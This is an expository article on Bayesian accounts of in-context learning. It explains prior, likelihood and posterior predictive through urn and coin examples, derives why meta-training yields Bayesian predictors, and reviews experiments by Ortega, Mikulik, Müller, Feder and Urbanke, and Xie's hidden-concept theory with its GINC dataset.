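# Bayesian accounts of in-context learning as a single predictor, and their limits

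## In-context learning and Bayesian prediction

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from the text or examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits the concept to Tom Brown and colleagues, who presented the language model GPT-3 in a 2020 paper. Researchers have since offered several explanations. One group of explanations treats the trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which spreads probability over many hypotheses about where a text comes from and shifts that probability as the text goes on.

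A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, developers run a very large number of sequences through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the actual next token. In-context learning happens after pretraining, when the weights are fixed and only the prompt changes.

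*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Without the first two lines, "Marie Curie was" could continue in many ways ("a physicist", "born in Warsaw"), and the examples make a nationality much likelier. OpenAI did not explicitly train GPT-3 to learn from examples. The prompt is also unlike ordinary text, since biographies tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and rarely from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

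This literature uses "task" to mean the hidden rule behind a sequence, here "name the person's nationality". A task can be as rich as the topic of a document or as simple as the mix of balls in an urn. In each case the model receives only what the task produces.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write θ for a task. A Bayesian predictor needs two ingredients. The prior, p(θ), is the probability it gives each task before the prompt begins. The likelihood, p(prompt | θ), is the probability that task θ would produce this particular prompt. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each task in light of the prompt:

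$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')}$$

The forecast of the next token then averages the forecasts of all tasks, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

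If the tasks form a continuum, integrals replace the sums. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses another statistical name for this procedure, Bayesian model averaging. The predictor averages over the tasks without having to select one. When the posterior concentrates on a single θ, the result looks as if one task had been selected, but the formula is the same.

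### Two urns

Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and draws again. The predictor receives the list of colors so far and must give a probability that the next ball is red.

The first predictor has a prior with only two urns in it, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, each with probability one half. Before any draw it forecasts red with probability 0.55. Now two reds come up. The first urn produces two reds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The posterior probability of the 80% urn is therefore 0.64 / 0.73, or about 0.88, and the forecast of red is

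$$0.877 \times 0.8 + 0.123 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74.$$

The second predictor has a uniform prior over all urns, so that every share of red from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. Its posterior predictive has a very simple form, known as Laplace's rule:

$$p(\text{color} \mid \text{draws}) = \frac{\text{count of that color} + 1}{\text{number of draws} + \text{number of colors}}$$

After two reds this gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, the integral of θ² over the same range is 1/3, and their ratio is 0.75. The rule is equivalent to starting the count with one ball of each color already drawn.

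So far the two predictors are almost impossible to tell apart. But suppose the balls come from an urn that is half red, which is not on the first predictor's list, and 100 draws give 50 reds. A red and a blue have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the 80% urn and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 30% urn, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favor of the 30% urn by about 1.31. After ten balls, half of them red, the odds are roughly 4 to 1 and the first predictor's forecast of red has dropped to 0.40. After a hundred, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 and its forecast has settled at 0.30, while Laplace's rule gives 51/102 = 0.50.

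| Draws so far | Forecast of red, two-urn prior | Forecast of red, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 red out of 2 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 red out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50 red out of 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the first predictor calculates correctly, but its prior gives the half-red urn a probability of zero, and no number of draws can change that. Further draws can only make it more confident in the better of two wrong answers. Its restricted prior helps when the balls do come from the 80% urn, as in the row above. There, ten draws bring its prediction to 0.80, while Laplace's rule reaches only 0.75 because of its uniform prior.

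### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the network architecture behind most language models) on draws from urns of this kind. They first made a list of urns by sampling at random from a distribution in which every mix of colors is equally likely, with between 8 and 16 colors. Each training sequence consisted of draws from one urn on the list. They varied the number of urns, which they call the task diversity, from 4 to 4,096.

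This design suggests two priors, each defining a Bayesian predictor. The *memorizing predictor* has a prior that covers only the finite set of tasks seen in pretraining, like the two-urn predictor above. With more urns, it still calculates the probability of the observed colors under each urn, then averages the urns' mixes, weighted by those probabilities. The *generalizing predictor* has as its prior the full distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. In the urn experiment, this predictor follows Laplace's rule.

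Both names can be slightly misleading. A memorizing predictor memorizes tasks rather than sequences, so it handles a sequence of colors that never occurred in training well if one of the listed urns produced it. A generalizing predictor generalizes only within its prior. If an urn's contents change halfway through, for example, Laplace's rule keeps counting the balls drawn before the change along with those drawn after it.

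The same two predictors appear in linear regression, the other standard test setting. Each task is a list of coefficients, and the prompt shows inputs with the noisy outputs those coefficients produce. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives both solutions. The memorizing predictor, called dMMSE, averages the coefficient lists seen in training, weighting each list by an amount that falls exponentially with its squared error on the prompt. If the full distribution of coefficients is a bell curve centered on zero, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

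Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, draw a similar distinction between "skill recognition", the selection of a rule already met in pretraining, and "skill learning", the acquisition of a new rule from the prompt. They use Bayesian inference as the framework for skill recognition and function fitting for skill learning. But the urn examples show that Bayesian inference can also describe learning something new. Laplace's rule finds the right mix for an urn that was never listed in advance, and it differs from the equally Bayesian two-urn predictor only in its prior.

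Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol can pick up one prior rather than another. They used coins, which are equivalent to urns with two colors. They trained one two-layer transformer on sequences from coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins and scored them by log loss, which is higher the less probability a forecast gave to what happened. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on two coins had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, which matches well within the measurement error of 0.015. The training prior was clear in this experiment because the two-coin network was trained only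 on those two coins, which were not drawn from a wider distribution. The result of Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiment is harder to predict because the training data come from the listed urns, while the list itself comes from a broader distribution.

### What a single-predictor account claims

In a single-predictor account, a trained network's in-context behavior is the posterior predictive of one Bayesian model. The same prior p(θ) and likelihood p(· | θ) must give, through the formula above, the network's output probabilities for every prompt. No real network matches exactly, so tests measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and on which prompts.

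The word "every" matters in this claim because some prompts barely distinguish the candidate priors. A researcher who tried only the prompt "red, red" would find 0.74 or 0.75 and learn almost nothing about the network's prior. On the long half-red prompt, the candidates' predictions differ by 0.20. Good average performance on prompts that resemble the training data is therefore weak evidence for any particular prior.

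A single prior can produce both memorizing and generalizing forecasts. Suppose a prior puts half its probability on the two listed urns and spreads the other half evenly over all urns. Its forecast after the hundred half-red draws is 0.50, because by then the evidence favors the even spread by more than a thousand to one. A network can thus look like the memorizing predictor on some prompts and the generalizing predictor on others and still satisfy the account, as long as the prompt alone determines which one it resembles. The usual versions also tie the prior to the training data, so two networks trained on the same urns for different lengths of time should approximate the same predictor, though perhaps not equally well.

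A Bayesian account must also specify the tasks, because any network that assigns probabilities to sequences is trivially the posterior predictive of a model whose only hypothesis is the network's own distribution. The account becomes testable once a researcher specifies the tasks and the likelihood independently of the network's outputs. This is easy in a synthetic experiment, but nobody has written down the prior for a large language model. Some transformers are even built to make Bayesian predictions under a known prior. As *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) explains, *prior-data fitted networks*, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, are trained on artificial data from a chosen prior so that they output its posterior predictive.

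This account describes the network's predictions, not the circuits that produce them. As Feder and Urbanke write, "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Consider two machines that forecast the color of the next ball drawn from an urn. One keeps a posterior over thousands of possible urns and averages their predictions. The other counts the reds, adds one, and divides by the number of draws plus two. With a fine enough grid of urns, their outputs agree on every prompt, yet only the first contains anything resembling a posterior.

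In one experiment in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), each sequence reveals a secret one-to-one code on 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The correct posterior predictive for a symbol not yet seen gives equal probability to every unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and training used only 100,000 sequences, so the network could not have succeeded by recalling codes from training. It still matched the exact uncertainty to within roughly a thousandth of a bit. Agarwal and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the function from inputs to outputs, and do not claim that the network holds a posterior over its own weights. Zhang and colleagues also keep the two questions apart in their proofs. They prove that a perfectly pretrained model of any architecture performs Bayesian model averaging, and argue separately about how attention,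 the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, could carry it out.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Xie's group was the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In Xie's version, θ is a hidden concept that runs through a document. Zhang's group and several others followed with weaker assumptions about the data. A second version comes from meta-learning, the study of systems that train on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. Pedro Ortega and colleagues, working in that field, had arrived at the same kind of predictor by 2019.

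Wurgaft and colleagues contrast their own model, which weighs a memorizing predictor against a generalizing one, with earlier accounts that all "frame ICL as implementing a single predictor" (ICL is in-context learning). They cite Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for this, and later add four more groups, among them Allan Raventós and colleagues. Including Raventós's group needs some care, because their 2023 paper has "non-Bayesian" in its title. They measured their networks against the prior over the training tasks alone. By that standard, ridge regression does not count as Bayesian, although it is exactly the Bayesian answer under the wider prior.

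## Why training on many tasks should produce a Bayesian predictor

The usual training procedure for a language model only raises the probability of the actual next token. It contains no explicit prior and no instruction to apply Bayes' rule. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why this procedure can still produce a Bayesian predictor. They wrote a year before the GPT-3 paper and mostly had small recurrent networks in mind, but their core argument applies to any network that learns to predict sequences.

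### The training procedure

The procedure repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task θ at random from a distribution p(θ).
2. Draw a sequence from that task.
3. Reset the network's memory and feed it the sequence one item at a time, without revealing θ. Before each item, the network outputs a probability for every possible next item.
4. Add up the log losses, that is, −log of the probability the network gave to each item that came.
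5. After a batch of sequences, adjust the weights to lower the total.

Hiding the task matters because a network given the urn's composition along with the draws could output that composition and ignore the draws. Without the composition, the network can improve only by using earlier draws to predict later ones.

If training uses 1,000 sequences from each of the previous section's two urns, with 80% and 30% red balls, then on average 640 sequences from the first urn and 90 from the second begin with two reds. A third red follows in 512 of the 640 and 27 of the 90. The share of all "red, red" sequences that continue with red is therefore 539/730, or about 0.74, which equals the posterior predictive probability. The network only has to match this frequency in its training data, because the sampling procedure has already weighted the two urns correctly.

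The argument doesn't require pretraining text to be sorted into labeled tasks. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, treat each document as a task. Ortega and colleagues argue that even one endless stream of data would be enough. A network with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly, and the stretches between returns then work like separate training sequences, each with its own hidden θ. With a single stream, however, it is hard to control what the network learns to adapt to.

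### Why the posterior predictive minimizes the loss

Write x for a whole sequence and q(x) for the probability the network gives it, which is the product of its next-item probabilities. The expected loss is

$$L(q) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \sum_{x} p(x \mid \theta)\,\bigl[-\log q(x)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets doesn't depend on θ, because the network never receives θ. We can therefore sum over the tasks first. This gives the task mixture, p(x) = Σ p(θ) p(x | θ), which is the overall probability that training produces the sequence x. The loss becomes

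$$L(q) = -\sum_{x} p(x) \log q(x).$$

Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits it in two:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_{x} p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}} + \underbrace{\sum_{x} p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

The entropy depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same distribution, so the loss has exactly one minimizer, q(x) = p(x).

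A forecast of the next item is the probability of the prompt plus that item, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. For the minimizer this is

$$q(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})}{\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\,p(\text{next} \mid \theta, \text{prompt}),$$

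which is the posterior predictive. The derivation assumes nothing about the network's architecture. It also gives the prior a concrete meaning: p(θ) is how often training draws each task.

Jeon and colleagues prove the same result one prediction at a time. After any given prompt, a forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the posterior predictive by the KL divergence between the two. This excess can be small. Suppose that after "red, red" a network forecasts red with probability 0.80 instead of 0.74. Its expected loss on the next draw is 0.016 bits higher. Only 36.5% of sequences begin with two reds, so the mistake adds about 0.006 bits to the average loss per sequence. If a prompt never occurs in training, errors after it add nothing to the average, so the theorem doesn't constrain the network's forecast for that prompt.

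### Amortization and memory

A statistician would have to calculate the posterior predictive afresh for each new prompt. The trained network forecasts with fixed weights and doesn't explicitly do this calculation. Training has already done the heavy computation and stored the result in the weights as a general rule for turning evidence into forecasts. This is called *amortization*, by analogy with spreading a one-time financial cost over many later uses.

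To apply such a rule, the network has to keep track of the evidence so far, but it only needs a *sufficient statistic*, which is a summary of the past that supports forecasts as good as those from the full record. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, since their order has no bearing on the bias. Over ten tosses, a predictor has to make forecasts after zero to nine observations. There are 1,023 possible histories of those lengths but only 55 pairs of counts. Drawn as a diagram, the pairs form a lattice in which each toss leads one step towards more heads or more tails, and paths such as heads-tails and tails-heads meet at the same point.

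Ortega and colleagues looked for this lattice in a trained network. Their network had 20 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, a recurrent design that reads one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. They trained it on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long, then plotted its memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. Although nobody had programmed the network to count, the plot closely resembles the theoretical lattice, with histories that have the same counts landing close together.

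The evidence here is a picture of one small network. The theory also doesn't predict a perfect lattice, because the loss depends only on the forecasts, and a network can forecast perfectly even if it stores the irrelevant order of the tosses. Ortega and colleagues note that runs from different random starting weights can end up with different internal states. They also warn that sequences longer than those in training may lead to states the network never reached in training.

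### Behavior and computational structure

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both parts of the argument, the forecasts and the memory, on 14 tasks with known exact solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, which was a coin toss, a draw from three categories, or a number from an exponential or bell-curve distribution, with two or three priors for each type. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts to collect as much reward as possible. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The networks had an LSTM layer of 32 cells for prediction and 256 for the bandits, and the team trained ten networks per task.

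To compare behavior, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations, summed the KL divergences between the two sets of forecasts over each episode, and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. In the bandit tasks they compared total rewards instead, because several strategies can be equally good. After training, the two were "virtually indistinguishable" on these measures. In the episodes the paper illustrates, the match continued to step 30, though training episodes never went past step 20.

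Comparing the computations is harder, since a network's memory is a list of 64 or 512 numbers and the Bayesian agent's is a handful of counts or averages. Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of *simulation* from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be consistently translated into states of the first that give the same outputs. They trained a separate small network to find the best translation, and measured how well the states and the outputs matched.

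The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks very well. When the networks simulated the Bayesian agent, the outputs sometimes matched poorly, probably because of the leftover memory of order described above. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but may put the network in two different ones. Translating those two network states into the single Bayesian state loses the difference between them, so a translation back cannot recover both.

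Some of the structural evidence is weaker than it looks, because untrained networks gave similar results. Two to four dimensions, as many as the sufficient statistic needs, captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memory and 93% to 98% in the untrained networks' memory. The states of untrained networks also often translated into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones, probably because a large random recurrent network already maps different histories to different states. The match in outputs is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a random network to give correct forecasts.

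If a network already makes the Bayesian forecasts, its expected loss is at a minimum and further training shouldn't change its forecasts, so the Bayesian solution is a *fixed point* of training. This doesn't guarantee that a network starting elsewhere will get there, but in the team's experiments, ten runs from different random weights behaved differently at first and then all converged on the Bayesian behavior.

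### Training on a chosen prior

The theorem also gives a way to build a Bayesian predictor with a chosen prior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) use this idea in their prior-data fitted networks. They repeatedly draw a function from the prior, use it to generate a dataset, hide some of the labels and train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the data. The prior can be anything they can sample from, even if no formula for its posterior exists.

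The first test used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The transformer's mean predictions and uncertainty intervals nearly matched the exact ones. Its losses were close to the exact optimum on datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and more training brought them closer.

Next they made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown too, so the posterior predictive no longer had an exact formula. The methods can still be compared because, as derived above, the loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the method with the lower loss must be closer to the true posterior predictive. The transformer came closer than two standard approximations. Once trained, it was also more than 200 times faster than one of them and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the other. These speedups come from amortization and don't include training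 time.

Müller and colleagues also tried their networks on 20 small real datasets, with 30 labeled examples at a time. The best one, which used a prior over many kinds of neural network, had a better average rank than every conventional method in the comparison. It took 13 seconds for all 20 datasets, while XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, took about 20 hours, including tuning. This result is better evidence about the choice of prior than about Bayesian inference, because real datasets have no known prior and so no exact answer to compare with.

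The recipe also works when the prior itself is uncertain. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer on data from a mixture of 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, few enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimate. It used candidates on which even the exact method makes sizable errors, so that the transformer couldn't match it just because both were nearly perfect. The transformer's estimates still differed from the exact ones by far less than those errors.

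### What the prompt has to teach

So far the prior has been known to whoever runs the experiment. A network has to learn it from the training data, and Jeon and colleagues separate the cost of this from the cost of learning the task at hand. Suppose there are M documents of T tokens each. Let ψ stand for whatever the documents have in common, such as how often each task occurs, and θ for the task behind one document. The best achievable average loss per token is then exactly

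$$\underbrace{\frac{H(\text{document} \mid \theta)}{T}}_{\text{irreducible}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(\text{all documents};\, \psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning what is shared}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{I(\text{document};\, \theta \mid \psi)}{T}}_{\text{learning this task}}$$

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the average amount you learn about one variable by observing another. In the urn experiment, the first term is the randomness of draws from a known urn. The second and third terms are the extra prediction loss from having to learn how the urns were filled in general and which urn this is, respectively.

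The second term is divided by MT, the total number of tokens. With a large enough corpus it becomes negligible, even if the shared structure is very complex, and a new prompt only has to supply the information in the third term. If there are N possible sources, this is at most log N in total. For a million possible sources, that bound is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a prompt of 1,000 tokens. This is one explanation of how a model can learn from so few examples, since most of the learning happened during training and the prompt only has to identify the source.

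The same calculation explains the two-coin network's advantage of about 2.29 bits in the previous section. Not knowing which of two coins is being tossed adds at most one bit to the total prediction loss, however long the sequence. If the bias can be anything between 0 and 1, the added loss grows by about half a bit each time the sequence doubles in length. For a coin with bias 0.2, it reaches roughly 3.3 bits after 257 tosses.

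Jeon and colleagues also show that if the KL divergence from the true prior to the wrong one is finite, the total extra loss from using the wrong prior is finite too, and the extra loss per token shrinks towards zero. This guarantee does not apply to the two-urn predictor on the half-red urn, where the divergence is infinite.

These results describe an ideal learner that applies Bayes' rule to the whole training corpus. Under the assumptions about the data, no learner can have a lower expected loss. A real network, trained by small adjustments to its weights, can do worse, and the decomposition doesn't give the size of the gap.

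### Transformers against the exact optimum

In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke measured this shortfall directly by running small transformers and exact Bayesian predictors on the same sequences and comparing their losses in bits. Besides the coins, they used sequences of up to 64 symbols in which the next symbol depends on the current one. Most of these sources have hidden regularities, so seeing what follows one symbol helps predict what follows another.

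In the hardest case there are 16 symbols, and each stands for a hidden pair of values, the first with two possibilities and the second with eight. The two values change independently. A predictor that works out which symbol stands for which pair has much less to learn, but the assignment of symbols to pairs is different in every sequence. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments, which no transformer of this size could do one by one. The table shows the extra loss on the next symbol, compared with a predictor given the true rule.

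| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.0378 |

The larger networks clearly found the pairing. They were further from the optimum earlier in the sequence, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the averaging is hardest to imitate at this stage, because the evidence has ruled out many pairings but isn't yet enough to identify the right one.

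They then changed the test conditions without retraining. In one test, networks that had learned a fixed pairing of 64 symbols received sequences with scrambled labels, so the pairing no longer held. The Bayesian predictor keeps using the old pairing, and after 1,024 symbols its extra loss was still 2.299 bits, compared with 2.309 for a two-layer transformer. This agreement is stronger evidence than a match on ordinary sequences, because scrambled sequences are so improbable in training that the network could have handled them quite differently with almost no effect on its training loss.

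Another test changed the rule for one or both parts of the pair in the middle of a sequence. For the Bayesian predictor, two changes should add exactly twice as much loss as one. Doubling the extra loss from one change gives 0.345 bits, and the transformer's extra loss from two changes was 0.350 bits. This test is weaker because any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

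The largest of these networks had 26 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. Every training sequence came from a freshly drawn source, and Feder and Urbanke expect the match to break down where pretraining data lack this property.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem says what the minimizer of the expected loss is. For a real network to end up there, three conditions have to hold.

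Training needs enough data for the average loss over the training sequences to be close to the expected loss. If a developer reuses a small set of sequences, a network that memorizes them gets the lowest training loss. Even with an endless supply of sequences, if they all come from a fixed list of tasks, the mixture p(x) contains only those tasks, and the minimizer is the memorizing predictor. A network that acts like the generalizing predictor after such training has not reached the minimum, though it may be close.

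The network must also be able to represent the solution. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with networks that received only a window of the most recent observations, and performance was much worse when the window was short. In Feder and Urbanke's pairing experiment, four times as much training reduced the two-layer network's gap to the optimum only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests a limit on what two layers can do.

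Finally, training must reach the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", since it depends on the architecture, the training method and the difficulty of the tasks. For an eight-layer network, doubling the training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences cut the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, so 12.8 million sequences were too few for the network to reach its best performance.

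Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem only describes the end of training. Before that, the excess loss measures how far a network is from the posterior predictive on average, but not in which direction. Two networks with the same loss can make different forecasts, since one may give too much weight to early evidence while the other ignores part of the prior. In Mikulik and colleagues' experiments, the forecasts at different points of an episode improved at different times during training, and the derivation doesn't predict that order. It also doesn't rule out a network passing through a different predictor during training, including one that handles new tasks better than the final one.

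## Inferring a hidden concept from the prompt

In the meta-learning version, every training sequence is a small learning problem. But language models train on articles, stories and web pages, which rarely look like a list of worked examples. Xie and colleagues try to explain how such a model can still learn from a list. They propose that a hidden concept underlies each document, and that a network has to infer this concept to predict the later words. The same inference then works on a prompt whose examples share a concept.

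### Documents and prompts

In this theory, documents come from *hidden Markov models*, which move through a chain of hidden states and emit a token at each one. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In the group's synthetic data, each state pairs an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality, and the pair determines the token, here "German". The property changes often but the entity changes rarely, so the text gives several facts about Einstein before moving to another entity.

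The concept θ is the table of probabilities for moving between states. A biography concept, for example, encodes the usual order of name, nationality and occupation. Generating a document means drawing θ from a prior p(θ) and running the corresponding Markov model for the length of the document. This is a task mixture like the one in the previous section, with concepts instead of urns. Xie and colleagues assume that the network has learned this mixture exactly, so its forecasts are the posterior predictive. They then have to show how the posterior predictive behaves given a prompt.

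A prompt contains n examples of k tokens each. In each example, the first k − 1 tokens are the input ("Albert Einstein was") and the last is the output ("German"). All the examples follow the same prompt concept, θ\*, but each starts from a new hidden state. A delimiter, such as a line break, follows each example, and the prompt ends with an input without its output.

Each example in a prompt starts afresh, which makes the prompt very improbable as a document. Every join between two examples, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", multiplies the prompt's probability by another small factor.

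The low probability of the joins would do no harm if it were the same under every concept, because it would cancel in Bayes' rule. But a wrong concept may make the joins more probable than θ\* does, and then each join counts as evidence for the wrong concept. Every example comes with a join, so the false evidence grows as fast as the true evidence, and adding examples does not make it negligible. Suppose each example provides 3 bits of evidence for θ\* over some rival and each join provides 2 bits against θ\*. After ten examples, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for θ\*. If each join provides 4 bits against θ\* instead, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 for the rival.

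The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the standard result on such questions, shows that a posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameter. It typically assumes that the observations are independent or come from the model's own distribution. The examples in a prompt satisfy neither assumption, so Xie and colleagues needed a different proof.

### How the evidence adds up

Write Sₙ for the n examples, x for the final input and y for its output. Dividing the posterior predictive by a constant, the probability of the prompt under θ\*, gives

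$$p(y \mid S_n, x) \;\propto\; \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}\; p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

The fraction shows how well θ explains the prompt compared with θ\*. Its logarithm per example is the average log-likelihood ratio:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)}$$

The fraction therefore equals exp(n·rₙ(θ)). It is always 1 for θ\*. If rₙ(θ) converges to a negative number for every other concept, the fractions for those concepts shrink exponentially as n grows, and θ\* alone determines the forecast.

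To find where rₙ settles, it would be convenient to add up the evidence one example at a time. But under the pretraining distribution the examples are not independent, because the hidden state at the end of one affects the start of the next. The delimiter nearly breaks this link. Xie and colleagues assume that certain hidden states always emit the delimiter and that no other states do, so a line break reveals that the chain is in one of those states, though not which one. They also assume that the probability of moving to a delimiter state is above c₁ under θ\* and below c₂ under every other concept, and that the probability of starting a document in one is between c₃ and c₄. Then, up to a bounded factor per example, the probability of the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its examples Oᵢ:

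$$p(S_n, x \mid \theta) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} O(1)\; p(O_i \mid \theta)$$

This approximation shifts rₙ by at most ε_delim = 2(log c₂ − log c₁) + log c₄ − log c₃. The fresh starts add at most ε_start = log(1/c₈), where c₈ is a lower bound on the probability that a document under θ\* starts in any given state.

As n grows, the average evidence per example approaches its expected value, which splits into one KL divergence for each of the k tokens. Write KLⱼ(θ\*‖θ) for the average divergence between the prompt's distribution for the j-th token of an example and the forecast under θ. The limit then satisfies

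$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta) \;<\; -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \| \theta) \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The right side is negative when the summed divergence exceeds the two error terms. Xie and colleagues call this the *distinguishability condition*. If it holds for every concept other than θ\*, the model's top prediction approaches the most likely output for the task, and in the limit no predictor has a lower error rate. The proof also assumes that θ\* is one of the pretraining concepts and that the fresh starts are similar enough to what normally follows a delimiter that they don't change which output is most likely.

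The sum covers all k tokens of an example, including the input. Longer examples therefore make the condition easier to meet, and the inputs can help identify the concept even if the outputs carry little information.

### Concepts that are too similar

If the concepts form a continuum, some are arbitrarily close to θ\*, and the condition fails for them. These concepts make similar predictions to θ\*, so the failure may not matter much. It could matter if the small divergence falls entirely on the output token, the only token that counts towards the error rate.

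Xie and colleagues prove two results for this case. The first applies when forecasts change smoothly with θ, and its bound on the excess error is roughly proportional to (ε_start + ε_delim)/(k − 1). The bound is looser if some changes to θ affect the forecasts much more sharply than others. The second doesn't require smoothness, but the length of the final input must be random, so that the error rate averages over token positions. In both results, the error bound falls as the examples get longer, but it may not reach zero however many examples the prompt contains.

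All these results concern the error rate of the top prediction. *In-Context Learning, In Context*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, points out that a model with the lowest possible error rate can still differ from the Bayesian predictor in other ways. The essay also cites two criticisms by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. One is that the theory makes very strong assumptions about how the prompt's task relates to the pretraining mixture. The other is that the task is closer to completing a sequence than to classification, because the output is just the next token that the concept would generate.

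### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, the group built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). It has 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens, drawn from five equally likely concepts. Ten entities and ten properties form a table of 100 cells, most filled with random tokens from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150. All five concepts share this table and differ only in how likely each property is to follow another. The group trained transformers and LSTMs on the documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each, using 2,500 prompts for each combination of example count and length.

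Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. A further test compared short and long examples in GPT-3, using short passages from LAMBADA, a text-completion benchmark. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy and five long ones 70.7%. Repeating the five short examples to match the length of ten gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These results fit the idea that extra length helps only when it adds new evidence, but the differences are small.

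Three changes to the synthetic setup made in-context learning fail:

- With only one concept in the training data, additional examples no longer improved accuracy.
- With random transitions, every pair of neighboring tokens still occurred in training, but no concept connected them.
- With prompts from five new concepts, the network did not extrapolate.

The first two failures suggest that the network needs training data in which inferring a concept is useful, and that familiarity with the token pairs is not enough. A memorizing predictor would show the third failure, since its prior contains only the five training concepts.

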